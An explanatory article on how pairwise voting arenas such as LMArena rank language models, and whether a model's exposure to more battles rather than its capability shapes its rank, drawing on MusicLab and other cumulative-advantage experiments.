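# Cumulative advantage in pairwise arena rankings: do they measure a language model's capability or its exposure?

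## How blind votes become a ranking

A pairwise arena is a website that ranks large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site computes a score for each model from many such votes and publishes a ranking by score. Visitors write the questions and their preference is the only standard, whereas most other tests of language models use a fixed set of questions with known right answers.

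The best-known of these sites is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It began in spring 2023 as a UC Berkeley project run by the research group LMSYS. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena's overview page (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models for text chat alone, and the company also ranks models for code, images, video and other tasks. Model developers follow the ranking closely and cite it. Constantin (2026) says in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that every major lab uses it, and that Arena now earns money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling labs and other companies detailed analyses of its users' judgements.

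### One battle

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt. The site doesn't suggest prompts, so users can ask for anything. They see two anonymous answers side by side and can vote for either one. Chiang and colleagues also describe buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Users who can't decide can keep chatting with the same pair until they pick a winner. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

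Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, which keeps a famous name from swaying it directly. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes don't count towards the ranking. In a blind comparison, users can still try to identify a model by asking who made it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that detects such prompts and discards the conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. Another filter reduces the number of votes from the most frequently repeated prompts, removing around 10% of votes, and a third excludes users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary.

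Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from a second source. Arena turns a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, so two anonymous models continue an existing conversation. Arena found that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. It added terms to its calculation to account for both effects.

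### Elo, then Bradley-Terry

LMSYS first turned votes into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players have used for over sixty years. Each player carries a rating $R$. Before a game between A and B, the two ratings give A an expected score of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after the game A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

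Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. With $K = 32$, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points and the opponent loses 16. If the winner had started 200 points ahead, it would gain fewer than 8, because it was already likely to win.

Under this rule recent games weigh more than old ones, so the order of the games matters. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it suits language models rather badly, and LMSYS dropped the rule in December 2023, when it had 130,000 votes. Its update that month, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explained that most models do not change once released, and that LMSYS had the complete record of battles and so did not need to update ratings one game at a time. The Elo ratings had also been unstable. LMSYS had tried to tune $K$, then resorted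 to shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and pooling the results. Sensitivity to settings is a general weakness of Elo. In a comparison of rating systems reported in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Elo rankings depended heavily on how the user had configured the system.

The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor one fixed strength, $\xi$, and makes the chance that model $m$ beats model $m'$ depend only on the difference between their strengths:

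$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The calculation uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the result. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), the Bradley-Terry estimate converges to the true strengths as votes accumulate, if such strengths exist, while the Elo estimate never converges.

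The two formulas for a win have the same shape. Multiply $\xi$ by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, add a constant, and a Bradley-Terry strength looks like a chess rating. The Arena score is a strength on that scale. The constant is arbitrary, so a score means nothing alone and only gaps between scores carry information. Take a lead of 25 points:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-25/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.866} \approx 0.536$$

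The higher-rated model should win about 53.6% of battles between the two, counting a tie as half a win. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead means 76%.

Assuming that each model has a single fixed strength is a strong assumption. Companies can alter a hosted model without telling anyone, so LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 49 points apart. The formula also can't represent a model doing unusually well against one particular rival. Arena has since extended the calculation, for instance to adjust for the style of an answer, but its core is still one number per model.

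### Intervals and ranks

Scores based on a finite number of votes have some error, so Arena prints a margin beside each one. A score of 1527 ± 10 means an interval from 1517 to 1537. The example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code for the rankings, uses 95% intervals. If Arena collected many new sets of votes and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Arena used to estimate the margins by repeatedly drawing thousands of votes at random from its records and refitting the scores. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same answer with far less computing.

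Chiang and colleagues tested their intervals on votes simulated from a made-up set of strengths, and the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but it can't show whether one number per model describes real voters well, because the simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula by construction.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of Arena's rankings, listed these ten text models as the leaders for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The last column applies the formula above to the gap between each model and the leader.

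| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 | 53.3% |
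| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 | 53.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

First place and tenth are only 26 points apart, which means users would prefer the first-placed model's answer about 53.6% of the time. If the two were compared only through direct battles, with no ties, it would take roughly 750 votes to shrink the margin of error on that win rate to 3.6 percentage points, its distance from an even split. For the 7-point gap between first and second, it would take more than 9,000.

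So the rank alone promises more precision than the votes can support, and Arena has tried two ways of dealing with this. Under the original rule of Chiang and colleagues, a model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, which left many models sharing a rank. The current rule, which Arena's *Ranking method* sets out, gives every model its own "raw rank" by score and prints a "rank spread" next to it. The two ends of the spread come from the intervals:

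- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

In mid-November 2026, shortly before Gemini 4 Neon joined Arena's text leaderboard, the leader scored 1526 ± 10, an interval of 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval began above 1536, so the leader's best possible rank was 1. Two models had intervals that reached above 1516: the second (1522 ± 5) and, by a single point, the third (1511 ± 6). The fourth model's interval ended at 1513. The leader's spread was therefore 1 to 3. The old rule would have ranked the top three joint first and the next five joint third.

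Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap, which is a conservative test. The first and third models were 15 points apart. If their errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be about √(10² + 6²), or 12 points, which is less than the gap. So the evidence that the first model was ahead was somewhat stronger than the overlap suggests.

### Vote count, win rate and score

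The "Votes" column shows how many comparisons a model took part in, according to Arena's guide to its leaderboards (2026), so a defeat adds one just as a victory does. The ranking does not add up these votes, so "vote-count leaderboard", as people sometimes call a table like this, is a loose name. Of the ten models above, the leader has the fewest votes, and Claude Opus 4.6, with almost twenty times as many, is eighth. Further down the mid-November table, an Anthropic model in 262nd place had 194,909 votes.

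In August 2025, Arena's vote counts rose while the scores stayed the same, because Arena began to count battles against models it no longer lists. The score calculation had always included those battles.

A model's win rate, the share of its battles that it wins, depends on its opponents. In a sample of battles that Chiang and colleagues examined, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time against Llama-2-13b, a small open model, and 76.3% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo. If a model with a score of 1400 meets only opponents at 1300, it should win 64% of its battles. A model with a score of 1500 that meets only its equals should win 50%, even though it is stronger by 100 points. The Bradley-Terry calculation exists largely to correct for differences in opponents, and Arena also gives extra weight to battles between rarely shown pairs.

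A model's score also depends on the prompts, because it combines results across topics in whatever proportions users ask about them. Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on recommending films.

A model's score can rise even when its vote count falls. When Arena excluded ties from its mid-November table, the leader's vote count fell by almost a quarter, from 4,273 to 3,309, but its score rose from 1526 to 1550. Ties pull estimated win rates towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between strong and weak models' scores. Excluding ties widens those gaps.

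The vote count has two uses, and in theory neither rewards a model for being popular. Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. More votes also generally mean a narrower interval, which is ± 3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and ± 10 for the leader.

Some models have appeared in far more battles than others. Does that exposure itself raise a model's rank, or does the ranking reflect the models' capabilities?

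## Cumulative advantage and the MusicLab experiments

Sociologists were asking a similar question about scientists, and later about pop songs, long before anyone ranked language models. They use the term cumulative advantage when early success itself raises the chance of later success. In 1968 Robert Merton described how this happens with scientific credit and called it the "Matthew effect", after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. When a famous researcher and an unknown one do similar work, the famous one gets most of the recognition, which makes the next success easier. *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality*, a 2006 review by Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich, extended the idea to any process in which being ahead helps someone get further ahead. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues,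 2016) lists social influence, legitimacy, visibility and learning as ways this can happen.

Cumulative advantage is hard to detect because early success can be followed by more success without it. A good song attracts more listeners than a bad one in both January and June simply because it is good. To distinguish the effect of quality from cumulative advantage, researchers have to repeat the same process several times from the same starting point, or assign early success at random and measure later success.

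### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is an urn with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance that both are blue is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one of each. The same thing happens with more draws. Any particular sequence of $k$ red and $n-k$ blue draws has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so

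$$P(k \text{ red draws out of } n) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every result from no reds to all reds is equally likely. If the drawing goes on forever, red's share of the balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a fair coin, the share of heads would settle at one half every time.

Early draws have the most influence. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with the larger share. By the hundredth draw, one more ball moves the share by less than a percentage point. Someone who started watching then would see a stable lead for one colour and might well look for a reason, though the colours don't differ in any way that matters.

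### Eight histories of one market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a way to let the same market develop several times. Its website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by bands that neither a college radio DJ nor a music editor recognised. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars, and then chose whether to download it for free.

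The site assigned visitors at random. One in five, about 1,400 people, entered the independent condition and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and developed separately.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, 7,149 visitors saw the songs in a three-column grid, which the site shuffled for each person. In experiment 2, 7,192 new visitors saw a single column. The site sorted that column by downloads in the social worlds, most popular first, and shuffled it for the independent group.

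Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, $m_i$, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. They defined its quality as its market share in the independent condition. Quality in this sense isn't musical merit; it is what these particular people chose when they couldn't see one another's choices. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

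$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} |m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S} m_k}$$

where $S$ is the number of songs. $G$ is 0 if all songs have the same share and close to 1 if a single song has everything. The unpredictability of a song is the average difference between its shares in two worlds, taken over all pairs of the $W$ worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{W}\sum_{k=j+1}^{W} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{\binom{W}{2}}$$

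The market's unpredictability is the average of $u_i$ over the 48 songs. The independent condition had only one world, so the researchers split its visitors at random into two halves, each about the size of a social world, and compared the halves. They repeated the split 1,000 times.

The Gini coefficients and listening rates in the table below come from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. The unpredictability values come from Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*.

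| | Experiment 1 (shuffled grid) | Experiment 2 (sorted list) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, social worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, social worlds | 0.008 | 0.0127 |
| Chance of trying the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of trying a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

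In both experiments, songs' market shares were more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent one. They were also more unequal in every world with a sorted list than in any world with a grid. Unpredictability is how much a song's share typically differed between two worlds. With the sorted list, this was 1.3 percentage points, or about 60% of the average share of 2.1% (1/48). The difference between two halves of the independent group was 0.4 points, which is the noise to expect from groups of 700, since those people had no influence on one another.

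The data files that Salganik (2008) describes in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* show how one song's downloads varied across the eight worlds of experiment 1. "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky had 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads. The average is about 23, and half the song's downloads in the independent group is 22. If visitors had chosen independently, nearly all eight counts should have fallen between 14 and 33, but 10, 40 and 37 did not.

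Quality still affected a song's success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but Salganik and colleagues saw almost every other outcome. In *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) derived a rule that often picked out the eventual winner soon after a world was under way. An urn behaves the same way, since nobody can tell beforehand which colour will lead, but a few dozen draws give a good idea.

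The evidence on inequality is stronger than the evidence on unpredictability. Success was less predictable in the social worlds than in the independent condition in both experiments (p < 0.01). Unpredictability rose by about another 50% from experiment 1 to experiment 2, but the p-value for that rise was about 0.06, so the evidence that stronger influence makes success less predictable is somewhat weak. Besides the sorting, the layout changed from a grid to a column between the experiments, and the share of visitors who were women rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues didn't think the change of audience had mattered much.

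The MusicLab researchers acknowledged that their experiment was unlike a real market. It had no advertising, no critics and no friends to talk to, and each person could take part only once. They expected social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory. They also guessed, without testing it, that success would have been less unequal but harder to predict if the songs had been closer in quality.

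### A new audience and a false ranking

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-list experiment, whose participants had been mostly teenagers, with an older, more male and more international audience. They e-mailed 13,546 participants in an unrelated online study, and those e-mails and the web posts that followed brought in 2,930 visitors. These visitors tried about twice as many songs per person as the original participants and liked them less, rating them 2.6 stars on average compared with 3.3.

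Success was again more unequal and less predictable where visitors could see download counts, and inequality in the social worlds was about the same as before. Unpredictability seemed lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspected this was because people who try seven songs instead of three or four are less likely to miss a good one. That seems plausible, but this experiment had only two social worlds, so there was only one pair to compare.

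Individual songs fared differently with the new, older audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but the older audience ranked it fifth in one world and sixth in the other.

Salganik and Watts also asked how well one result predicts another. They compared each prediction with a baseline that gives every song an equal share. Knowing the same audience's independent choices reduced the baseline's error by 38% for a social world in the new experiment, but by only 16% for experiment 2. Knowing how the songs had done in a social world with the other audience was of almost no use, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other. They called these comparisons purely suggestive because they hadn't designed the experiment to make them.

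In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking in two worlds after a start-up period. They swapped the download count and list position of the most popular song with those of the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Visitors then continued downloading songs without knowing that the counts were false.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs rose back up the ranking. According to the figures in Salganik's data guide, the false ranking also led visitors to try fewer songs and download fewer, with 1.1 downloads each in the inverted worlds against 1.4 in a comparison world with true counts.

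### Trying a song and liking it

A high download count could lead more people to listen to a song, or it could make those who listen like the song more. Sorting the list by download count gives popular songs a further advantage by placing them at the top of the page.

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the first two experiments with a model in which a visitor first picks a song to try and then decides whether to download it. The chance of trying song $i$ is

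$$P(\text{try } i) = \frac{V_i\,(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_j V_j\,(\alpha A_j + D_j)}$$

$A_i$ is the appeal of the song's title, estimated from how often the independent group clicked on it. $V_i$ is the effect of the song's position on the screen, and $D_i$ is its number of downloads so far. Someone who has tried the song downloads it with probability $q_i$, which doesn't depend on the song's popularity.

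This is an extended Pólya urn, where $\alpha$ corresponds to the balls in the urn at the start. Krumme and colleagues got the best fit with $\alpha = 900$ for the grid and $\alpha = 200$ for the sorted list. Each world ended with roughly 1,000 downloads, when the download counts carried about as much weight as the titles in the grid and about five times as much in the list. For the sorted list, the model gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52, against 0.51 in the real data, and an unpredictability of 0.012, against 0.0127. The fit for the grid was slightly worse.

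Even without visible counts, visitors in the independent condition of experiment 2 were more likely to try songs near the top of the column, and also the last one. In experiment 1 the site shuffled the positions, so the visible counts alone made people three times as likely to try the most popular song as an average one. The much larger gap between the most popular and average songs in experiment 2 came from counts and position together.

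Krumme and colleagues conclude that social influence affected only which songs people tried. The raw download rates fit this conclusion fairly well. In experiment 1, 30.2% of listens in the social worlds led to a download, compared with 29.3% in the independent condition. In experiment 2, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. Ember Sky's song mostly fits too. 124 people tried it in the world where it had 40 downloads, and 48 tried it in the world where it had 10.

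The argument is weaker where it relies on the finding that, in the independent condition, a song's download rate was unrelated to the appeal of its title. Nobody in that condition saw download counts, so the finding can't show whether counts change how much people like a song.

The later experiments are also harder to interpret. With the older audience, 19.3% of listens led to a download in the social worlds and 14.3% in the independent one. True download counts lead people to better songs, which could explain the gap. In the inverted worlds, however, the counts at first led people to worse songs, yet the download rates were 17.6% and 17.1%, no lower than the 16.9% in that study's independent condition. This may be because the best songs recovered, or because high counts made people judge songs a little more favourably. Most of the effect in MusicLab came from which songs people tried, but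 the data don't rule out a small effect on how much they liked them.

### Field tests

On websites that show existing ratings, those ratings can considerably influence how people judge. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. An up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average.

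The down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also many up-votes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. The down-voted comments ended with slightly higher scores than the untouched ones, though *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the difference was not significant.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check whether an early up-vote changed opinions or merely drew in people who vote up everything, because it observed the same users many times. The same groups of users voted up more often when they saw a favourable score, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The fake votes also brought more people to vote, but the team found little sign that they brought a different kind of person.

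The effect also depended on the topic. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while comments on economics, IT and general news did not. Duncan Watts of the MusicLab team wondered whether the resistance to down-votes was specific to a site whose users were already generous.

A team led by Arnout van de Rijt created early successes on four websites in 2014. The sites were Kickstarter, where people fund projects; Epinions, where they review products; Wikipedia; and the petition site Change.org (Healy, 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). On Kickstarter, the team donated to 100 of 200 projects that nobody had yet funded. Those 100 projects were about twice as likely as the others to attract further donations, according to the State University of New York, where van de Rijt then worked.

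Twice as much funding did not produce twice as much success, according to University College London's release on the study, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). Projects that started with four donations later collected eight times as many as projects that started with none, but only about twice as many as projects that started with one, and that last difference was not statistically significant. The gifts also did not change how many projects reached their funding goal.

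Petitions showed the weakest effect. Adding twelve signatures to a petition raised the average number of later ones from 1.74 to 2.32, a difference that could have been due to chance. Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 400 petitions they created about economic inequality, which they started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Excluding people who signed several of the petitions, these gained an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 more signatures, respectively. The effect was real but tiny, at about one additional signature for every 150 initial ones. Change.org let the team add at most 60 signatures to each petition, too few to reach the site's "popular" page, so the test measured only the influence of the visible count, not the extra exposure that a successful petition gets.

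### How long an early lead lasts

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, makes the main case against reading too much into MusicLab. He accepts that people follow the crowd but argues that they rarely follow it closely enough to keep an inferior option in front. Suppose people choose one after another between A and B, and most would prefer B if left alone. A can hold on to an accidental lead only if

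$$P(\text{next person picks A}) \;\ge\; \text{share of earlier people who picked A}$$

In the Pólya urn, neither side is inherently more appealing, so nothing works to shrink a lead. Real people also have their own tastes. In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A unaided, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If newcomers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them pick A. That is a majority but well below 95%, so A's share falls, the next people see a weaker signal, and the lead gradually disappears.

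An undeserved lead can take a very long time to disappear, however. If newcomers give weight $w$ to the crowd and $1-w$ to their own taste, the gap between A's current share and its natural share shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-w)}$, where $n$ is the number of people who have chosen. Under the halfway rule ($w = 1/2$), $n$ has to quadruple for the gap to halve. If people put 90% of the weight on the crowd, $n$ has to grow about a thousandfold. A lead that is temporary in theory may therefore last longer than the market does.

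Van de Rijt reanalysed the original MusicLab data by splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and comparing the songs' order in each half with their order by quality. In experiment 1, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78. Chance variation would have limited it to about 0.79 even without social influence, so the order had almost fully corrected by the later half. In experiment 2, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a ceiling of 0.75. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the inverted worlds, where the swap had favoured the worse song of a pair, that song's advantage also shrank.

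These results don't contradict the 2006 paper, which measured differences in market share, not rank. Van de Rijt accepts that influence exaggerates the gap between a good song and a slightly better one, and he doesn't dispute that the size of a hit was unpredictable. He claims that the better song usually ends up ahead. Simulations by Krumme and colleagues suggest that this could be slow when the list is sorted. After 100,000 listens, forty times as many as in an actual MusicLab world, simulated listeners were trying better songs, but unpredictability had fallen only from 0.012 to 0.0083.

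Because MusicLab stopped before its worlds had settled, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between two options, such as wallpapers, pieces of music or ideas for helping the environment. A control group chose without seeing what others had picked, which showed which option people preferred. Everyone else saw counts of earlier choices, which he had rigged so that the less-liked option began with about 93% of them. The first hundred people split roughly evenly, but the better-liked option eventually won a majority in all seven cases.

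In a further condition, with 550 people, he also limited each newcomer's choice to the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the software recorded another choice for it, so an unpopular option rarely got a chance to compete. Under this rule, the less-liked option keeps its lead if more than half of those who see both options pick it, which happened in two of the seven cases. In the choice between film stars running for president, 53.6% picked it, which is within the margin of error of an even split. The result was clearer for the environmental ideas, where 55.1% picked the option that only 31% of the control group had preferred.

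When people saw the same rigged counts but could always choose either option, only 35.5% picked that idea. The likely reason for the difference is that limited exposure kept the counts lopsided, and the lopsided counts kept influencing people's choices. Van de Rijt concludes that researchers should look for the cause of lasting undeserved success mainly in whatever stops people from trying the alternatives. In an arena, that would be the site's rule for choosing the two models in a battle.

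## The argument from MusicLab to arenas

Arena's rule for drawing models shows some of them more often than others. That suggests an argument that exposure helps to make an arena's winners, as it helped to make MusicLab's hits. The argument has four premises:

1. Arena shows the models that win early more often.
2. Appearing in more battles raises a model's later score.
3. So the final order depends on early luck.
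4. So the ranking does not track capability.

Premises 3 and 4 are supposed to follow from the ones before them, but neither does without extra assumptions.

### What would confirm or refute each premise

Premise 1 concerns the site's rule for drawing models, so a record of which models appeared in which battles could settle it. The premise would be false if Arena drew models uniformly, or gave extra battles only to models whose scores were still uncertain. Arena's statements support the premise. In 2025, Arena wrote that it samples the best models more often "to improve the user experience". Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform" but higher for new and leading models. The increase for new models doesn't support the premise, because they get it before they have won any battles.

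Premise 2 is harder to test. The cleanest test would be to enter two identical copies of a model, choose one at random to appear in many more battles, and repeat this with many models. If the more exposed copies scored higher on average, the premise would be true. Existing leaderboard data are a poor substitute. If premise 1 is true and Arena shows good models more often, those models will have both high scores and many votes, even if the extra battles don't affect their scores.

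Testing premise 3 would require running several separate arenas with the same models but different voters, then comparing the final rankings. The rankings would differ somewhat anyway, because each arena would have a finite number of votes. Only differences larger than this sampling noise would support the premise.

The first two premises could be true and the third still false. Suppose one of two equally good models gets 20 points ahead by luck, and the extra exposure adds 5 points. Once later votes have averaged out the luck, a lead of 5 points remains. That lead brings only enough exposure to add about 1 point, so the gap shrinks. A lead gained by luck lasts only if the resulting exposure adds at least as many points as the lead itself. This condition resembles van de Rijt's condition for crowds.

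Testing premise 4 requires comparing arena scores with independent tests of what models can do. The argument has two gaps here. First, luck might decide the order of nearly equal models while the ranking still separated strong models from weak ones, much as MusicLab's best songs never did very badly. Second, quality differs from capability. The closest arena equivalent to MusicLab's measure of quality is the win rate a model would have under equal exposure, and premises 1 to 3 are about whether the ranking departs from that win rate. Capability is what a model can do on tasks, and voters may well prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a dull correct one. So premise 4 could be true even if exposure had no effect.

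### Downloads and battles

The two settings differ in ways that matter mostly for premise 2.

| | MusicLab's social worlds | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| What the chooser sees | Names of songs and bands, with download counts | Two answers, without names or scores |
| Who decides what to show | The site lists all 48 songs and the visitor picks which to hear | The site draws two models |
| Measure of success | A count: downloads, or the share of all downloads | A rate: wins relative to losses, adjusted for opponents |
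| Effect of a rejection | None on the song's download count | A loss, which lowers the score |
| Parallel histories | Eight in each experiment | One |

Most of the social influence in MusicLab affected which songs people tried. Arena users can't choose which models compete in a battle, and they aren't shown other users' opinions beside the answers. If early success leads to more success in an arena, it probably does so through the site's rule for selecting models, or through what developers do with the results.

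The way each site measures success matters at least as much. An extra listener could only help a MusicLab song, because a visitor who disliked it left its download count unchanged. In an arena, a model can lower its rating by losing an extra battle.

In experiment 1, Ember Sky's song had four times as many downloads in its best world as in its worst, but more than twice as many people had tried it in the best world. The share of listeners who downloaded it was 32% in the best world and 21% in the worst. Scoring the song by that share removes much of the difference in its success, and chance could explain the rest. MusicLab's results would have looked much more predictable if its charts had ranked songs by the share of listeners who downloaded them.

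The lack of parallel histories affects premise 3. Salganik and colleagues could see that a hit in one world had done poorly in another. Arena has a single history, so a model that leads because of early luck looks the same as one that leads because voters prefer its answers.

### 9,000 battles against 1,000

Suppose two models and all their opponents are equally good. One model wins 4,500 of 9,000 battles, and the other wins 500 of 1,000. Ranking by total wins, as a download chart ranks songs by total downloads, would put the first model ahead 9 to 1. But both models won 50% of their battles, so Bradley-Terry gives them the same score.

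Their margins of error do differ. For a model that wins about half of its $n$ battles, against opponents whose scores are already known, the 95% margin in Arena points is roughly

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}} \times \frac{400}{0.25 \ln 10} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the win rate, and the last factor converts a small change in win rate into points. The margin is about ±7 points for the model with 9,000 battles and ±22 for the model with 1,000. In this case, exposure changes the score's precision but not its expected value.

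Low exposure makes a lucky high score more likely. The model with 1,000 battles has about an 18% chance of scoring more than 10 points above its true strength, compared with about 0.3% for the model with 9,000.

Further exposure then tends to remove the effect of luck. Suppose a model's capability merits 500 wins in its first 1,000 battles, but it gets 530 by luck, which puts its score 21 points too high. Arena treats it as a leading model and includes it in another 8,000 battles, and it wins half of them. It now has 4,530 wins from 9,000 battles, and its score is only 2 points too high. Premise 1 is true in this example, but the extra exposure nearly eliminates the undeserved lead, whereas in MusicLab an early surplus of downloads attracted more downloads.

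In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe a small experiment on the real site, in which they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, which by the formula above suggests about 1,000 battles per copy. With margins that wide, chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places early on, but not whether the luckier copy would have stayed ahead.

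### Earlier versions of the analogy

No one seems to have applied MusicLab itself to a leaderboard of language models, but several authors have come close.

LayerLens, a company that offers its own AI evaluations, describes the loop most directly in its blog post *The Great AI Benchmark Mirage*. It argued that Arena favours models with high past win rates, which therefore get more pairings and exposure, "reinforcing their lead". That amounts to the first two premises. But the post doesn't explain how more pairings would raise a score, and the example above shows that they needn't.

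Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, were more careful. They plotted each company's best Arena score against the number of models it had released, with larger markers for companies whose models had appeared in more battles. Companies with high scores tended to have more models and more battles. They accepted that capability was an important factor and suggested that exposure "may confer additional advantages", such as better selection among models and adaptation to the kinds of prompts Arena users write. The chart can't establish that exposure raises scores, because Arena shows leading models more often, which would produce a similar pattern.

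Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reran MusicLab with language models as the audience in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They created 168,480 artificial listeners from 13 models and offered them 48 newly generated songs as titles and lyrics. Each listener picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. The researchers hid earlier recommendations in some worlds, displayed the counts in others, and in others also sorted the songs by count.

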